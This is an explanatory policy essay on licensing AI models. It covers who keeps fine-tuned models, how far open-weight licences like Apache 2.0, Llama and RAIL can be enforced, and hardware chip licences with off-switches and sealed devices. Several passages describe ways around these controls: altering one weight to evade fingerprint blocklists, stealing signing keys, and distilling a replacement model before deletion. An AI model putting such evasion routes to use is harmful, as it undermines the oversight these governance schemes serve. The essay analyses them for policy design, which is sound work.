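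The guidelines contain a more useful idea in a footnote. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's service, who counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights. A licensing scheme could build on this by keeping developers responsible for altered weights that they hold and test, so that their customers would need no separate licence. Someone who wanted to fine-tune a private copy of a model with dangerous abilities would need permission, and the modified model would have to pass the original's safety tests before anyone used it. Neither requirement would be worth imposing for a model that drafts letters.

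### Who keeps the fine-tuned model?

A fine-tuned model combines the developer's weights with the customer's examples, so both have some claim to it. Copyright may not settle those claims. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) doubt that copyright protects weights at all, since it requires a human author. They also find it unclear which altered models would count as derivative works. The contract therefore has to specify who may keep and use the fine-tuned model. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), advice on the EU rules from the law firm Orrick, suggests that a developer could limit the kinds of fine-tuning it allows and reserve a right to audit. The contract could also state that releasing the altered model under the customer's own name creates a new licence and makes the customer the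 provider.

A model fine-tuned on a developer's service normally lasts only as long as its base model. OpenAI scheduled its fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to stop on 23 October 2026, along with the base models. A customer asked in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* whether the money spent on a model would be wasted once OpenAI retired its base. But Microsoft promises to keep fine-tuned models running for a time after it retires their base models.

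Deletion costs the customer less if it keeps the training examples. Suppose the medical software firm paid doctors $450,000 to write examples and spent $50,000 on training and testing its add-on. If it loses the add-on, it can train another model on the same examples for roughly $50,000, provided it can get a licence for one. Getting that licence should be harder for a firm that lost its last one for misuse than for a firm whose supplier merely retired a model.

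Returning the model to the developer can be worse for the customer than deleting it. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so an add-on trained on patients' records might reveal some of them to the developer. The developer may also compete with the customer, and would be getting the doctors' work for free. Return makes most sense where the developer already has the altered weights, or where an investigator needs a copy as evidence, though an independent body would be a better keeper of that copy than the developer.

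A fresh licence preserves the most value, because a new holder can keep using the model once the issuer has checked both the holder and the model. It suits the sale of a business, where the buyer wants the add-on and has done nothing wrong. It also suits cases where the issuer withdraws the original model because of a newly found flaw. Some fine-tuned versions may not have inherited the flaw, so the issuer could suspend them all and restore each one that passes a test.

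If the hospital's security engineer fine-tuned a model as part of her job, the model should stay with the hospital when she leaves, and her successor should need his own approval to use it. She shouldn't keep a copy, even if her next employer has a licence for the same base model, because the copy may contain details of weaknesses in the hospital's network. If she fine-tuned it in her own time, with her own approval and data, she has a good claim to take it with her.

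| Event | On the developer's computers | On a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer revokes the licence for misuse | The developer switches the model off and keeps a sealed copy as evidence | The holder gives an independent body a sealed copy and deletes the rest |
| The original model proves to have a flaw | The developer suspends the model, tests it and restores it if it passes | The holder stops using it until it passes a test |
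| The maker leaves her job | It stays in the employer's account, and her successor applies for approval | It stays with the employer, and she deletes her copies |
| The owner sells the business | The developer pauses access until it has approved the buyer | The buyer gets a licence before receiving the model, and the seller deletes its copies |

The last column depends heavily on licence holders deleting files when nobody can watch them. Even a holder who does delete the files may already have used the model's answers to train another model. A licence to fine-tune should therefore state whether its terms also cover models trained on the fine-tuned model's output. Otherwise, a holder who expects to lose his licence can train a replacement and then delete the original as the issuer asked.

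## Can a licence be enforced once the model has been downloaded?

When the Commerce Department's letter arrived in June 2026, Anthropic could switch Fable off for every customer within hours. If it had published Fable's weights, it could have stopped further downloads from its own site, but copies already downloaded would have kept working.

Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99 per cent of them obey an order to delete it. That leaves 100 copies, and anyone who has one can post the file again. The people who ignore the order are also likely to include those the issuer most wanted to stop.

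Many people use open models without having a copy, through a hosting company that can close their accounts just as the developer of a closed model can. A licence is harder to enforce against someone who has the weights on hardware she controls. The issuer can threaten to sue her under the licence that came with the download, or try to ensure that her chips won't run without permission.

### What the licence texts allow

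Apache 2.0, a licence written for ordinary software, is the most common one for open models. It grants copyright permission that is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", and anyone who later receives a copy gets the same permission from the developer. A user who passes the model on must include the licence text and mark any files she has changed. She loses her patent permission if she claims in a lawsuit that the model infringes a patent, but nothing she does with the model ends her copyright permission. The developer can release the next version on stricter terms, but it can't change the terms of copies people already have.

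Meta's licence for its Llama models looks much more like a personal licence. It is described as non-transferable, bans certain uses, and lets Meta terminate it for a breach, after which the user must delete the model. But the ban on transfer has little practical effect, because a user may give the model to someone else along with a copy of the agreement, and the recipient then has a free licence of his own. The main exception is companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model, which must ask Meta for a licence directly.

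Responsible-AI licences let people copy and adapt a model but restrict what they do with it. For example, the licence for BLOOM, a multilingual language model, forbids using the model to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who shares a model under such a licence generally has to impose the same restrictions on the recipient. The version for the image generator Stable Diffusion describes its copyright permission as irrevocable, but also reserves the developer's right to restrict misuse remotely. The developer can't do this when the model is on a computer disconnected from the internet.

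Use restrictions were fairly common by the start of 2024. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) examined more than 170,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face for *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*. They counted 41,700 under RAIL licences and another 3,566 under the Llama 2 licence, together about a quarter of the total. When Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open models in January 2026, 61.4 per cent had a permissive licence, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Only 17.8 per cent had a custom licence that included rules on use, and 15 per cent stated no licence. The two counts measure different things, so they don't show that RAILs have declined.

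Some developers publish a model under Apache 2.0 but list forbidden uses on their website. Alibaba does this with most of its Qwen models, which made up 19.2 per cent of the 500. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence tends to override the list, because Apache grants broad rights and sets out all the conditions for passing the model on, none of which concerns use. The list may also fail as a contract. American courts are reluctant to enforce terms that a user could have found through a link but never had to notice, and Alibaba's model pages didn't mention the policy.

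### What remains if copyright doesn't cover weights

A licence is useful to its issuer only if acting without one is unlawful. For open models, copyright would usually make it unlawful, but copyright may not apply. Schönherr's *Licences for local AI models* (2025), a law firm's briefing on Austrian law, explains that copyright protects software only where a programmer had some creative freedom. People choose how to arrange a model's layers, but technical requirements dictate much of that choice. A training program, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, which are the valuable part.

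Selecting the training data may not give a developer copyright in a model's weights, because nobody who selects the data can foresee the individual weights. A developer could reply that a photographer owns the copyright in a photograph because she chose the scene, even though the camera fixes every detail. But the photographer can see roughly what picture she will get. Chae and colleagues also doubt that developers own copyright in weights, and note that no court has settled the question.

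If copyright doesn't protect weights, the developer has to rely on contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. Suppose the medical software firm accepts Meta's terms, downloads Llama and gives a copy to a supplier without passing on the agreement, and the supplier uses it for something the terms forbid. Meta could probably sue only the firm, and would first have to prove that the firm had accepted the terms. If the weights were protected by copyright, Meta could also sue the supplier for copying them without permission, even though the two never dealt with each other. Trade-secret law doesn't protect weights that the developer itself has published.

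In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers whose applications it had approved. Within about two weeks someone had posted them for anyone to download, and the people who got them that way had no contract with Meta. Schönherr points out that developers of closed models avoid this problem because secrecy gives them control without any intellectual property right.

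Written terms still have some effect. McDuff and colleagues list court orders to stop and damages as the remedies for a breach, and argue that the terms deter misuse even without aggressive enforcement, because companies employ lawyers to make sure they comply. That is plausible for a hospital group, which is easy to identify and has money to lose, but much less so for a criminal, whom the developer can't identify and who is already risking prison. A state could make it an offence to run certain models without a licence, whether or not copyright covers them, but it would still have to find the people doing it.

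### How a chip licence works

A chip licence would make the hardware refuse to work without permission, so that the issuer wouldn't have to find anyone. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe three components: the licence itself, a meter that tracks how much the chip has done, and a mechanism that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. In a design by Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the process has five steps:

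1. The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends that number to the issuer.
2. If the issuer approves, it writes a permission that includes the number and signs it with a secret key.
3. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key built into its circuits. The public key can verify a signature but can't produce one, so nobody can forge permissions by opening up the chip and reading it.
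4. The chip adds the permitted amount of computation to its allowance, then subtracts from the allowance as it works.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops.

The random number stops the owner from using the same permission twice. The chip doesn't need an internet connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests carrying the permission to it on a physical drive.

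Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and the issuer grants it 10²¹ operations. At full speed, the allowance lasts a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. To revoke the licence, the issuer declines to sign the next permission. A chip working at full speed will then stop within 11.6 days, or after 5.8 days on average if the decision comes at a random moment. A "stop" signal would be faster, but the owner could block it by unplugging the network cable. Blocking a permission wouldn't help her, because the chip needs it to keep running.

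How long revocation takes depends on how the issuer writes the permission. The same allowance would last 23 days on a chip running at half speed, and could last almost indefinitely on an idle one. An issuer that signed ten permissions in advance would have to wait up to 116 days. The issuer should set an expiry date as well as an amount of computation, and avoid signing far ahead. But if permissions are very short, a hospital could lose its model during a network failure. Petrie suggests permissions that last for days, which leaves time to deliver the next one by another route.

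The chip could also slow down instead of stopping. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one proposal in which a chip without a valid licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance, so a one-day job would take more than three months. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence, so the basic idea is commercially practical. But Intel's customers mostly want a working product with support, whereas an AI licensing scheme would have to withstand owners who are prepared to attack the chip.

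Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small locks across each chip, each controlling a function the chip needs. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. Each lock takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would use about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

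A more ambitious design would let a chip enforce detailed rules as well as a cap on total use. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can inspect everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the chip.

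Such a device could demand an "operating licence" before it performed certain actions, such as a very large training run. A developer might get the licence by passing an audit and lose it if the issuer declined to renew it. An issuer could also require a licence for any use, which would let it disable the device remotely by refusing one. To limit that power, Petrie and colleagues suggest baseline rules that would always let the device do some things without a licence, such as work in a small cluster or run a model that the authorities had already approved as safe. They compare these rules to a bill of rights. But an issuer couldn't reliably correct a mistake in the rules later, so a model approved as safe would stay approved even if it turned out to be dangerous.

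The most useful part of the design for licensing individual models may be what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment. A developer would encrypt a model's weights so that only particular sealed devices could decrypt them. The hospital group could then run a restricted model in its own building without its patients' records leaving, but an engineer who copied the file and took it home couldn't run it. The hardware would therefore enforce the ban on transfer that the licensee had agreed to. If the devices also needed a current operating licence, the developer could revoke access to a model it no longer held. This would only work for weights that had never circulated unencrypted, so it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

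Very little of this exists yet, although some of the parts do.

| Part | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Suspending a customer who rents chips | In use |
| Software that reports a chip's identity and location | In use |
| Signed firmware and secret keys built into chips | In use, mainly to protect customers' data |
| Counters that record a chip's operations | In use for debugging, but not secure against the owner |
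| Licences added to current chips by a firmware update | Design |
| Thousands of locks built into each chip | Design |
| Sealed case with a second processor | Design |
| Permissions that several governments must sign | Concept |

Ansari says on-chip meters and off-switches need further research, and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop them. Enough of the new chips would then take another four years to come into use, so a project that started now would be ready between about 2032 and the end of 2034. A firmware update could arrive much sooner, but it would be easier to defeat, and the chip's owner would have to install it.

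Congress is closer to requiring chips that officials can locate than to requiring chips that need a licence. The time a chip takes to reply to a server can show roughly where it is, because a quick reply to a server in Malaysia can't have come from thousands of miles away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers had demonstrated the method on H100s by September 2025. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks, into the annual defence bill. Nvidia's tracking tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and the company will make some overseas cloud providers use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and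 tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

Knowing where a chip is doesn't let anyone turn it off. The Act wouldn't allow officials to disable a smuggled chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, plans a stricter bill for next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. He suggested something similar in May 2025, which would be much harder than locating a chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

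### Old chips, stolen keys and privacy

Chip licences would not affect chips that companies have already bought unless the owners accepted an update. Manufacturers keep producing chips without this licensing built in, so each year of delay adds to the number that no issuer can control. O'Gara and colleagues therefore prefer methods that can be added to existing chips. In any case, chip licences would not cover models small enough to run on a desktop computer, and Petrie and colleagues accept that their scheme could govern only work that needs a great deal of computing power.

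A thief who copied the signing key could write unlimited permissions for every chip that accepted it. If someone destroyed the key and all its backups, those chips, including the ones in hospitals, would stop working permanently once their allowances ran out. Petrie suggests giving each batch of chips a different key, which would limit the damage from a theft, and requiring several parties to sign each permission. Requiring several signatures would also make it harder for one official to cut off a critic, but it could delay an urgent renewal and would give each necessary signatory a veto.

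Foreign governments would also object, because a country whose banks and hospitals ran on licensed chips would depend on whoever held the key. Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable. They could buy chips from a manufacturer that left out the lock, even if those chips were slower.

A simple chip licence needn't reveal much about its user. The issuer has to know which chip the licence is for and how much computation is requested, but doesn't have to see anyone's prompts. Privacy becomes a problem when the issuer wants to know what the computation was for. The sealed device could check some facts and report only the result, for instance that a training run had stayed below a limit. But an investigator who wanted to know whether someone had used a model to plan a burglary would need to see the conversation.

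### A meter can't tell which model is running

Computation allowances work well for limiting large training runs but poorly for limiting the use of a downloaded model. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which EU law presumes a systemic risk, would need 10,000 permissions of 10²¹ operations each, which the issuer would almost certainly notice.

Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so one permission would let a 70-billion-weight model process about 7 billion tokens, enough to run an agent that handles 5.5 million tokens a day for three and a half years. Fine-tuning also takes little computation. One permission would cover training a 400-billion-weight model on 6,000 short examples about 140 times. An attacker could therefore do the damage he intended while staying well within an allowance meant for an ordinary business.

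The sealed device could do better by checking a fingerprint of the weights, a short code calculated from the whole file. This works well with a list of approved models, because the device can refuse everything else. But an attacker could get around a list of banned models by changing a single weight, which changes the fingerprint completely and leaves the model behaving as before. A list of approved models would, however, stop the hospital group from running its own fine-tuned version until the issuer added it, and researchers would need approval for every experiment.

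Even a device that recognised the model wouldn't reveal what the user intended, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge, so a chip licence can't replace the checks that developers make on people.

For now, companies that rent out chips are better placed to enforce rules on large open models, because most individuals would have to rent chips to run one. These companies can ask customers who they are and close their accounts, which Ansari rates as something providers can do today. Customers could still split their work among several companies or use one in a country with laxer rules, and anyone who owned enough chips would avoid the check.

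### Open models a few months behind

Licensing a hosted model would achieve little if attackers could download an equally good one. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that gap applied to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, an open model with similar hacking skills would have appeared between August and November. But an average gap is a weak guide to any particular model, and benchmark scores may miss differences that matter in a real attack.

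A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them. If they repair 10 per cent of the remaining flaws in important software each month, they will have repaired 34 per cent of the original flaws after four months and 52 per cent after seven. Restricted access gives defenders that time only if they receive access early. A small hospital that waits six months for a developer's approval may find that attackers have already had an open model for two months.

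A strict licence can also push legitimate work towards models with weaker safeguards, especially when the hosted model is only slightly better. A company that finds the vetting slow or intrusive can wait for an open model and run it without telling anyone. The developer then loses a customer and can no longer see what the company does.

Licensing might lengthen the gap a little. Some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, and a provider that knows its customers is more likely to notice when one of them collects answers on a large scale. But licensing can't stop a well-funded laboratory from making the same discoveries independently. Chip licences could do more, by letting governments refuse permission for a large training run before there were any weights to publish. That would work only if most of the world's advanced chips had the locks and the governments that controlled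 the keys agreed on which runs to refuse.
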